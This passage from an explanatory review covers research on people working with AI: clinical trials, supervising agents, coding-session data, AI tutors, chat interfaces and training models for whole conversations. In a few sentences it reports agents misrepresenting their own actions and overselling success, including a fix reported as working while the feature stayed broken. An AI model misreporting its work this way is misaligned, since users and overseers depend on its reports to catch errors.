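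Other trials from the same period found more benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than how to diagnose them, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from newer models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The less experienced physicians gained much less when the models' output was biased.

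Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial that followed real patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI system. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The system, based on GPT-4o, read their notes as they typed and showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern. The officers didn't have to write a request, so the trial largely removed poorly written requests as a source of error.

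Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, though a large one was unlikely because treatment rarely failed in either group.

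The officers' notes did improve. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged about 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The reviewers considered the officers' decision about the advice justified in only 28.4 percent of cases.

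This looks like underreliance on a large scale, with some qualifications. An officer who followed most of the advice but skipped an unnecessary test would count as following it partly. The reviewers worked from records, without seeing the patient, and the median consultation lasted only 11 minutes. The trial had no group in which the AI's advice took effect automatically, so it can't show whether patients would have done better if the officers had followed more of the advice.

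### When beating the model is the wrong test

Many people can't hand a decision over to a model, however good it is. A clinical officer is responsible for a prescription, and an accountant for the accounts they sign. The relevant measure for them is augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it, and the pooled results on that measure are positive.

The person may also have information that the model lacks. Campagner and colleagues discuss what the psychologist Paul Meehl called broken-leg cases. A formula may predict well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that this person has just broken a leg should overrule it. Such knowledge lets people correct errors without making many right answers wrong, so it raises c much more than h.

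Tests of the model alone often leave out this advantage. In Goh and colleagues' trial, clinicians had prepared and summarized the cases, and the researchers warn that the results don't justify using the model without a physician. Models can do much worse when they have to gather the facts themselves, as they did in the tests with simulated patients. If a model scores 90 percent on prepared cases but only 80 percent in practice, the ratio a reviewer has to exceed falls from 9 to 4. The invented reviewer, with a ratio of 8, would then raise accuracy from 80 to 84 percent.

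The condition also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If each error the reviewer fixed would have done three times as much harm as each one they introduced, fixing 40 and introducing 45 would prevent much more harm than it caused. A pharmacist who catches a few dangerous doses may do more good than harm even if they also query many safe ones.

Even so, intervening doesn't always help. A user who knows that the leg is broken can often tell the model and get a new answer, in which case the problem was an incomplete request. Being responsible for a decision also doesn't make a person better at it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of people's skill with AI should measure whether they leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors.

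Users can apply the same test to their own work by recording each AI answer they change and noting later whether the change fixed an error, spoiled a right answer or made no difference. They don't need to know the AI's overall accuracy, because their changes improve the results whenever fixes outnumber spoiled answers. If spoiled answers are more common, users should change fewer answers in that kind of work or find a better way to check them first. The record won't include errors they accepted, so it's also worth checking a few accepted answers against an independent source.

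## Delegating long tasks to agents and supervising them

A chatbot user can read each reply before sending the next message. Someone who delegates a job to an agent may see nothing until the agent has taken dozens of steps, and later steps may already depend on an early mistake. The user's role shifts from doing the work toward checking it, often without having seen how the agent got its results.

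Suppose the treasurer of a sports club gives an agent access to the membership spreadsheet and the club's email account, and asks it to clean up the list and remind everyone who hasn't paid the £30 fee. The spreadsheet has 240 rows. The agent deletes 14 rows as duplicates, finds bank payments from 167 of the remaining 226 members, and emails the other 59. It then reports that it has removed 14 duplicates and sent 59 reminders.

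Two of the deleted rows belonged to children who share a name and address with a parent. The children hadn't paid, but the agent didn't email them because deleting their rows had taken them off the list. It did send payment reminders to 23 members who had already paid in cash, because the treasurer records cash payments in a notebook. Nothing in the report would make the treasurer suspicious, and nobody can unsend the emails.

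### How errors build up

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage accumulates when nobody checks a model's work. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, music notation and crystallography. Each edit came with a second instruction that reversed it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so a program could score the result by comparing it with the original.

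Each model made 20 edits in a row, half of which reversed earlier edits. The table shows how closely the document still matched the original for five of the models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
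| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

The last two rows show why a short trial is not enough to judge an agent. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. The damage usually came from a few severe errors rather than many small ones, so a user who checked only a few passages could easily miss it. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled essentially without loss.

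These were the leading models of spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. In the main test, the models had no tools and had to write out the edited files in full. Giving four of them basic tools lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points, but Laban and colleagues point out that tools might have helped a better-designed agent. The simulation had no user, so it shows what happens when people delegate without checking, not when they supervise carefully.

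### Checking work that nobody watched

A user can learn what an agent did from its report or from the log of its steps, but the report may be wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected users' accounts of failed delegation, includes cases in which agents misrepresented their own actions.

The log is better evidence, but people don't read it well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in the usual display of steps and summaries. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The extra confidence was therefore unjustified and might lead people to check less.

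Some mistakes are hard to see in the finished work because they come from a choice the agent never mentioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) focuses on these choices, including the assumptions agents make when a request is incomplete. In the club's case, the agent assumed that anyone without a bank payment hadn't paid. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing results can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise the work as it happens.

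Supervising an agent through a long task takes sustained attention, and people may not realize when theirs has lapsed. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe checking an AI's work less closely, but they didn't necessarily notice it at the time.

Programmers can check an agent's code with automatic tests, but the agent now often writes those tests too. Wang and colleagues point out that such tests are not independent evidence. If the agent has misunderstood the request, its tests may confirm the misunderstanding, so the user has to check them as well. Agents' code changes also tend to be longer than the reference solutions written by people, which gives the user more to read.

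### What developers do with an agent's code

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects for *SWE-chat*. The developers had opted in to a tool that records their conversations with agents and links those conversations to commits, the saved changes in a project's history. This let the researchers trace which lines an agent wrote and which of those the developer kept.

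Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4 percent survived into a commit. People deleted most of the rest before it was committed. Some of the deleted code may have been useful as an experiment. Developers don't seem to have merely moved or reworked it, because 92 of 100 deletions that the researchers checked did not reappear in any form. In the first release of the data, in April 2026, the survival rate was 44.3 percent. Agents may have improved since then, but the later release also covers many more projects and a different mix of agents.

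In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users pushed back after the agent had finished in 45.7 percent of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted it (4.5 percent). The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3 percent of turns.

The pushback figure includes users who changed their minds or added a requirement, so it is not an error rate. An AI model labelled the messages, and its pushback labels matched people's in only 79 of 100 cases. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, so the study provides little evidence about jobs that run for hours.

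Most sessions went fairly well despite all this correction. Another AI model rated each session from 0 to 100 for success, and 87.5 percent scored at least 50. People also rated 100 of the sessions, and 88 of those scored at least 50. A session can include frequent pushback and still succeed because the developer can keep correcting the agent until the result is good enough.

The ratings are probably too high for agents in general, because the recording tool doesn't save sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work. If those made up 10 percent of all sessions and each scored zero, the average score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9. The developers were also early adopters, and about 16 percent of the sessions came from the tool maker's own project.

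### When the agent writes nearly everything

Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code. Vibe coding accounted for 41.1 percent of the sessions, and its share rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in the latest months of the study. The table compares these sessions with those in which the developer and the agent both contributed code, and with sessions in which the developer wrote all the code and used the agent for other help, such as explaining existing code.

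| | Developer wrote all the code | Shared work | Agent wrote over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's code that survived | not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median AI cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 committed lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

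Sharing the coding with an agent looks better on cost, time and security than having the agent write nearly everything. The second approach costs an extra $1.79 per 100 lines, which is small next to a developer's wages, so the security difference matters more. An automatic scanner found about one new flaw in every 2,100 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, and one in every 6,700 when the work was shared. But scanners flag risky patterns that an attacker can't always exploit, and a third of the flaws in the study came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside build scripts.

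These results don't prove that sharing the work makes code cheaper or safer, because the researchers didn't assign developers to a way of working. Those who let the agent write everything may have been less experienced, or may have been building a weekend prototype that they would have secured poorly anyway. The cost difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the kind of request and project, but that adjustment can't remove differences in skill or care, and the security rates in the table are unadjusted. The time figures also leave out coding that people did outside the session, which makes the sessions in which they wrote more themselves look faster than they were.

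The higher survival rate for vibe coding is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have produced better code in those sessions, or the developers may have looked at it less closely.

### How much to hand over

Smaller pieces mean more interruptions but limit how far a mistake can spread. Suppose a job takes 40 steps, and each step has a 2 percent chance of a mistake that spoils everything after it. If the user checks only at the end, the chance of a clean result is

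0.98⁴⁰ = 45 percent

If a failed attempt at the 40-step job means starting again, the agent will take about 90 steps on average (40 / 0.446), and the user will review the whole job 2.2 times. If the user instead checks after every ten steps, and the agent repeats only the ten steps that failed, the average falls to about 49 steps (4 × 10 / 0.817), because each piece has an 82 percent chance of having no errors. The user does 4.9 reviews, but each covers only ten steps, so the user reads about half as much in total.

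This assumes that the user catches every mistake, which real reviewers don't, and leaves out the time lost in returning to the job. Checking each of the 40 steps would cut the agent's work a little further, but the user might as well do the job alone. Larger pieces make sense when the agent rarely fails at that kind of work, when a mistake would be obvious, or when starting again would take little time or effort.

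A user doesn't have to divide a long task into equal pieces. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents expose control points, the moments when an agent has to choose between approaches or commit to one. A user can set these points in advance by telling the agent to stop before it deletes, sends or buys anything.

The user also needs to state a test of completion before the work starts, preferably one that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. "I should be able to log in with this test account and see last month's orders" gives the user something to try, while "Tell me when the login page works" leaves the judgment to the agent. In one SWE-chat session, an agent reported a successful fix, and the developer replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. Baumann and colleagues also cite an analysis that found agents overselling their success in 1.8 percent of the sessions.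 At that rate, a user who delegates several jobs a day would encounter the problem before long.

### When to look in and when to interrupt

Checking on an agent usually takes the least effort after it has made a plan and before it has acted on it. Developers seem to know this. In SWE-chat, the step in which Claude Code finishes its plan made up only 0.1 percent of all the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted.

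An intervention can also do harm. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 397 tasks with different amounts of human involvement. GPT-4.1 simulated the humans, and the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 did 115 coding tasks and 30 research tasks in three ways: alone, with a simulated partner who worked with it back and forth, and with a more assertive partner who also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point.

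| | Alone | Partner | Assertive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks passed | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research tasks passed | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

With the assertive partner, 27 tasks succeeded that had failed with the ordinary one, but 13 failed that had succeeded. On the research tasks, eight changed from failure to success and seven from success to failure. An AI judge attributed seven of the 13 new failures to information that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input.

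Those causes are plausible but uncertain. Each task ran only once under each condition, so some results may have changed by chance, yet the judge never attributed a failure to anything other than those causes. The assertive partner also spoke up at a predetermined moment, whatever the agent was doing. A person who can see the agent's progress could choose a better moment, or a worse one if distracted.

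The most useful kind of intervention depended on the problem. When GPT-4.1 could only ask questions, it passed 29 percent of the tasks it had failed alone because of a hidden requirement, compared with 17 percent when it could only get feedback on its work. On tasks that needed repeated checking, it passed 31 percent with feedback and 14 percent with questions. Only a formal approval step always stopped the agent from taking actions that needed permission, such as changing a flight booking, without getting it. Allowing all three kinds of intervention usually worked no better than the best one alone, although the groups of tasks were small.

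It makes sense to interrupt an agent when it is working from a false assumption or is about to do something irreversible. If it is only slow or using an unfamiliar approach, it can usually continue until the next checkpoint. Minor improvements can also wait until then, because a new instruction partway through may distract the agent from work it would have done correctly.

### Repairing the membership task

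The treasurer's request combined three jobs, and the last was irreversible. It set no test of completion and left out the cash payments. A better first request would be:

"Make a copy of the membership sheet and work only in the copy. List the rows you think are duplicates, with your reason for each. Don't delete anything yet."

The treasurer can read 14 suggestions in a few minutes and will recognize the two families. That leaves 12 real duplicates and 228 members.

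For the next job, the treasurer needs a figure that doesn't come from the agent. The bank statements and the cash notebook show that the club has received £5,700 in fees, which is 190 payments of £30. The request can therefore be:

"Mark who has paid. The payments should add up to £5,700. If they don't, stop and tell me the difference."

The agent finds 167 bank payments, worth £5,010. The missing £690 is exactly 23 fees, which reminds the treasurer of the cash payments in the notebook. With those added, 190 members have paid and 38 have not. The treasurer waits until this point to ask for 38 draft emails, and reads the list of names before letting the agent send anything.

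The total would still be right if the agent credited a payment to the wrong person, so the treasurer should also compare a few names with the bank statement. The job now takes three short reviews. If the treasurer could have written the reminders in the time the reviews take, delegating has saved no time. METR's developer trials showed how badly people can misjudge such savings.

### Does delegating make people worse at checking?

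The treasurer caught the missing cash because someone at the club still kept a record of it. In other work, people need to know how something was made to check it, and they may lose that knowledge when an agent makes it for them.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code without being able to see it.

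| Question about the student's own code | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but when asked to recognize their own code, they scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. That isn't very worrying, because a supervisor doesn't need to remember which of two equivalent versions is in use. Knowing what a piece of code is for matters more, and students with the agent scored 23 points lower on that. The groups were about equal at predicting the effect of a change, which is probably closest to what a reviewer does.

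All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their page, using only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues found that the agent's users began with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood their code better than those who let it apply changes automatically (78 percent versus 62 percent). But the groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the first group already knew more about web programming.

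People may also give up sooner when they have to work alone after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could consult GPT-5, which already had the answers, while they solved problems. After roughly ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone.

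| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers screened everyone before the AI was available, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

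In that second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had AI. The participants chose how to use it, so the difference may be due to their motivation rather than how they used the AI.

The lower scores also don't show that AI damaged anyone's ability, because people without AI had practised on about a dozen problems and people who copied answers had not. The skipping is harder to explain by lack of practice alone, but participants may have skipped problems because they were paid the same either way and had just lost a tool that made the work easy. The researchers tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts an hour or grows with daily use.

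Unaided skill may matter less when AI is always available, just as few people worry that calculators have made them slow at long division. One student in the programming study asked why anyone should learn all this when the AI could do the building. People who used the agent did no worse when they had to extend their code without it, and for plenty of work, such as a web page made for fun, it is enough to see that the result works.

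Liu and colleagues answer that basic skills are also steps towards harder ones, so a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. That applies mainly to learners. People who already have the skill still need it to supervise the AI, which the reply leaves out. A reviewer is useful only for catching the AI's mistakes, and having the AI available doesn't help if it repeats those mistakes when it checks its own work. A different model or an automatic test can catch some errors, but someone still has to decide whether the test measures the right thing.

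The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. She observed that automating a process leaves people to monitor it and take over when it fails, but deprives them of the practice they need to do so. None of these experiments tested whether people who delegate for months become worse at spotting an agent's mistakes, which is the most important question. Until someone tests this, people who sign off on an agent's work have a reason to keep doing some of it themselves, especially the parts where they couldn't otherwise tell a good result from a bad one.

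## Training users, changing the interface or improving the model

Researchers and designers disagree about why people get worse results with AI models than the models can produce alone, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. If users lack skill, they need training. If the chat window gets in the way, designers should replace it. If developers have trained models to give single answers, they could train them for whole conversations instead. And if the models aren't good enough yet, users can wait for better ones.

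### Teaching people to write prompts

One reason to expect training to help is that the user's wording still matters when the model improves. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) showed this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they had 1,893 people try to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the best fifth. They randomly gave some people the older DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which.

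People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target picture than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3, they got 51 percent of the improvement. The other 49 percent came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the newer model could do. For example, if the old model had scored 60 and the new one 70, the new model would have scored about 65 with the old prompts.

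People of all skill levels adapted in this way by trial and error, without lessons. Seeing the target picture on the screen beside their attempts helped them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no such target, so they would learn much less by trial and error.

The evidence that prompting lessons help is weaker. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) compared three sets of advice on writing prompts. Participants wrote better prompts and had better conversations after the training, with no detectable difference between the three groups. Because every group received advice and had three practice sessions before it and three after, practice alone could explain the improvement.

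Trainees' opinions can't show whether training works either. Developers who tried *Prompt Coach* (2026), an AI tutor for writing prompts, rated whether they believed their new prompts could lead to better code, which measures their confidence rather than the quality of the code. The software engineering students in Sydney are a reason for doubt. Their course had taught them to state constraints and criteria, but few of their prompts set out what the wider system required.

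### Making people answer first

Another approach is to help people judge the AI's answer better. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an AI's advice. In one version, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another they had to wait for the AI's answer, and in a third they saw it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation.

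However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. Jain and colleagues cite this experiment to support the view that overreliance is often a reasonable trade between the effort of thinking and its likely benefit. If that's right, the low ratings are hard to avoid, because the designs work by making people do thinking they had chosen to skip. A company that competes for users has little reason to adopt such designs.

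Forcing can also make people trust the AI too little. Jain and colleagues mention later research in which taking people through the AI's work in several steps reduced blind trust but could lead them to reject good advice. The radiologists who had to diagnose knee scans before seeing the AI's opinion made most of their errors by sticking to their own diagnosis.

A forcing design can lead a reviewer to accept fewer of an AI's wrong answers and still lower overall accuracy. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right. A trusting reviewer corrects 2 of the 10 errors and changes 1 right answer to a wrong one, so 91 are right. With a forcing design, the same reviewer relies less on the AI and corrects 4 errors, but changes 5 right answers to wrong ones, so 89 are right.

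### Tutors that students use and tutors they ignore

Trials of AI tutors show that a lot can depend on who decides when people use the AI. These trials measure what students learn, usually with tests taken without AI, so they don't directly measure the gap between how well people perform with AI and how well the model performs alone.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini's tutoring feature in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the lesson's goal, put students in pairs to work with Gemini, and then led a discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent.

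Students in these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than students in classes that continued with ordinary lessons, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect may be much smaller. The comparison tested the whole package of tablets or computers, pair work, new lesson plans and AI, so it can't show how much the AI contributed. Google and Fab AI themselves call the teachers' part essential.

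The Tennessee results were weaker. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools where some students used Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during the daily remedial sessions they already had. These students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier studies found for Khan Academy without AI.

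One likely reason is that students seldom used the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with it when they did. According to Chalkbeat, Oreopoulos said that a keen student could use it well but most students don't. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasizes the study's larger estimate, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. As the founder of Khan Academy, he has a stake in a favorable result, and the figure doesn't isolate the tutor's contribution.

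Another AI tutoring programme, described by LA School Report, had low use like Khanmigo. Students were meant to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, or 3 and 8 percent of the intended time.

AI tutors may work when teachers organize their use and fail when students are left to themselves. The Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials fit that idea, but they also differed in the students' age and attainment, the length of the trial, the tests, and the lessons that the tutor replaced or supplemented. Qualified teachers are scarce in parts of Sierra Leone, which may leave more room for improvement there. A proper test would vary the supervision within the same schools.

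Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied supervision in 83 Indian schools that all had access to Khan Academy. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, they report large learning gains from the supervision. The trial didn't test an AI tutor, but it supports the view that access to a good tool does little unless someone makes sure students use it.

AI tutors can teach well when people use them. *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. The researchers had set the AI tutor's instructions in advance, so learners didn't need to know how to make a chatbot act as a tutor.

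### The case against the chat window

The usability expert Jakob Nielsen blamed the interface in 2023. He argued that chatbots require people to explain their problems in prose, which many can't do well, and he called this an articulation barrier. Extrapolating from literacy surveys, he thought half the population of rich countries probably wasn't articulate enough to get good results. He expected better systems to combine requests in ordinary language with the buttons and menus of older software.

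The estimate isn't based on a test of people using chatbots. The barrier itself has some support, because models diagnosed simulated patients less accurately when the patients spoke like people with little education. But in the same tests, accuracy fell much more when the models had to ask for the facts. So what people leave out seems to matter more than how well they write.

Ethan Mollick argues in One Useful Thing that chatbots bury the answer in long replies and offer to take up new topics, so users spend effort keeping track of the conversation. His main evidence is *Precision Proactivity*, a 2025 study by Lepine, Kim and colleagues. They recruited 38 finance professionals and analysed the work of 34, who had up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer with help from GPT-4o. The users' messages averaged 34 words, and GPT-4o's replies averaged 404.

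Valuation experts graded the reports on 101 small parts of the task. From the transcripts, the researchers estimated two kinds of mental load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the work, and extraneous load comes from the way information arrives, such as jumping from one part of the valuation to another. On a scale from 0 to 5, quality was about 0.47 points lower for each standard deviation increase in extraneous load, compared with 0.15 points for intrinsic load. People who used more of the AI's material tended to produce better work.

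The association with extraneous load was much stronger among the less experienced professionals (0.61 points) than among the more experienced ones (0.22 points, which could be due to chance). Changes of subtask introduced by the model predicted poor work more strongly than any other feature the researchers examined.

These findings are compatible with Mollick's argument but don't establish it. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the study couldn't compare interfaces. Nobody worked without AI either, so it can't show the productivity gain that Mollick mentions. Someone who doesn't understand a valuation may jump around more and also write a worse report, whatever the interface. The researchers also calculated mental load from the text rather than measuring it in the participants.

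Mollick also describes the user and the AI as making the mess worse together, but the transcripts support only part of this. Users' disorganized messages were followed by slightly more disorganized replies from the AI. Once the researchers accounted for each side's own habits, they found no reliable effect of disorganized replies on users' messages.

Some of the trouble may come from the length of the replies rather than from the chat window. A developer could shorten the replies without changing the interface, since the window can display a 40-word reply as easily as a 404-word one.

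Sam (2025), in *"AI" is bad UX*, objects to chat for a different reason. A program that talks like a person suggests that it can be treated like one, so people assume that it will notice its own mistakes, or that it has checked its work if it says it has. Sam thinks that the people who get reliable results are mostly programmers, who are used to distrusting interfaces and building safeguards around them.

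This could explain some overreliance, but Sam offers no experiment, and one of the earlier studies suggests otherwise. People who watched an AI fail at simple diagrams were hardly more put off than those who watched it fail at complex ones, though they would probably have doubted a person who failed at the simple ones. If programmers do well with the same chat window as everyone else, training might help too.

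### What could replace chat

One alternative is a tool built for a single kind of work. Mollick considers programming tools such as Claude Code the only complete examples, though he points to early attempts for other jobs. Google's Stitch turns a description of an app into a set of linked screens, and Pomelli creates advertising from a company's web address.

In Google's two health experiments, purpose-built chatbots with instructions for gathering information did better than plain ones. The results support designing a tool around a job, but they aren't evidence for abandoning chat, because both kinds of chatbot held a conversation and differed only in their instructions.

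Another option is an agent that works on the user's own files. Mollick messaged Claude from his phone and asked it to check whether a graph in a presentation was up to date. Claude searched his computer for newer data. After he sent a link to a more recent paper, it cut out the new graph and put it in the slide. With a chatbot, he would have had to find and upload each file.

Few experiments have compared agents with ordinary chat. The computer science students who had an agent finished their web page faster than those who had a chatbot. But that chatbot could give only short, general examples, so an ordinary one might have done better.

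*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides indirect evidence that chatbots help less when they can't use other software. In an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. On tasks that required other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was only $0.34 a minute and could have been due to chance. Participants had a plain chatbot with limited access to tools, so they had to do those steps themselves. Merali notes that the results may therefore understate what AI can do, but nobody in the experiment used an agent, so it can't show how much one would have added.

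A third possibility is for the AI to create an interface when the user needs it. Claude can already draw interactive charts in a conversation and adjust them on request. Mollick expects this to become common, but he cites no experiment comparing it or any of his other alternatives with chat.

An AI-generated interface also depends on a guess about what the user wants, and the image experiment shows how that can go wrong. Jahani and colleagues gave a third group DALL-E 3 but had GPT-4 rewrite their prompts without telling them. The rewriting was meant to improve the pictures, but it removed 58 percent of the newer model's advantage.

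### Training models for the whole conversation

Developers could also keep the interface as it is and change how the model behaves. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) try to correct standard training's focus on the next reply.

For example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. It could instead ask which method to use and how to handle errors. A judge who sees only the next reply prefers the code, because the benefit of asking appears only after the user has answered and the model has written the right program.

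CollabLLM therefore rewards a reply for where it leads. For each possible reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines three things:

reward = success at the task + rating for engagement − penalty for length

A reply's reward is averaged over the simulated continuations, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and cost.

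Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in this way. In tests with simulated users, its accuracy on difficult mathematics problems was 11.0 percent before training, 12.5 percent with an instruction to ask questions, and up to 16.5 percent after training. The paper's headline gain of 18.5 percent in task performance is relative, and the absolute gains on mathematics and code were only a few percentage points.

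The study also included 201 real people, recruited through Amazon's crowdwork platform. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the help of one version of the model.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who rated their document very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Users who found the conversation highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

Users of the trained model also spent 10.4 percent less time than users of the original. Instructing the original to ask questions didn't save time, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones.

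These results are encouraging because they come from real people, while much research on conversations relies on simulated users. But the participants rated their own documents, and people may think more highly of a text after discussing it at length. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, which favours a model trained for long conversations. Some might have been satisfied with the original model after three turns.

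The trained model sometimes asked for clarification it didn't need. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent before training. But it directly answered only 72 percent of clear questions, down from 90 percent.

The later *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the user's reply to a draft and then revise the draft accordingly. Adding this prediction reduced the number of user replies by 8 percent on coding tasks and 17 percent on writing tasks, and improved the results. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out how much each turn contributed to the final result, so that training can reward a useful question even if the conversation later fails.

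Simulated users tend to be too cooperative, and a model trained with them could learn to rely on users being clear and patient. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) addresses this by using real user histories to learn how people behave and how they differ. This approach prepared models for conversations better than a fixed user description did.

Two results suggest that models have a weakness in conversation, whoever they are talking to. The self-teaching in *Found in Conversation* let small models recover most of the performance they had lost when instructions arrived in pieces. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) had two models play cooperative games in which each had information the other needed. The researchers fixed the total amount of text and varied the number of turns. Conversation often worked no better than having one model summarize what it knew in a single message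 and the other act on it, although better results were possible. Human pairs did about as well as the models while using less text.

The games involved no users, so users' vague requests can't have caused that shortfall. But the games don't show how much of the gap in ordinary use has the same cause as that shortfall.

### Waiting for better models

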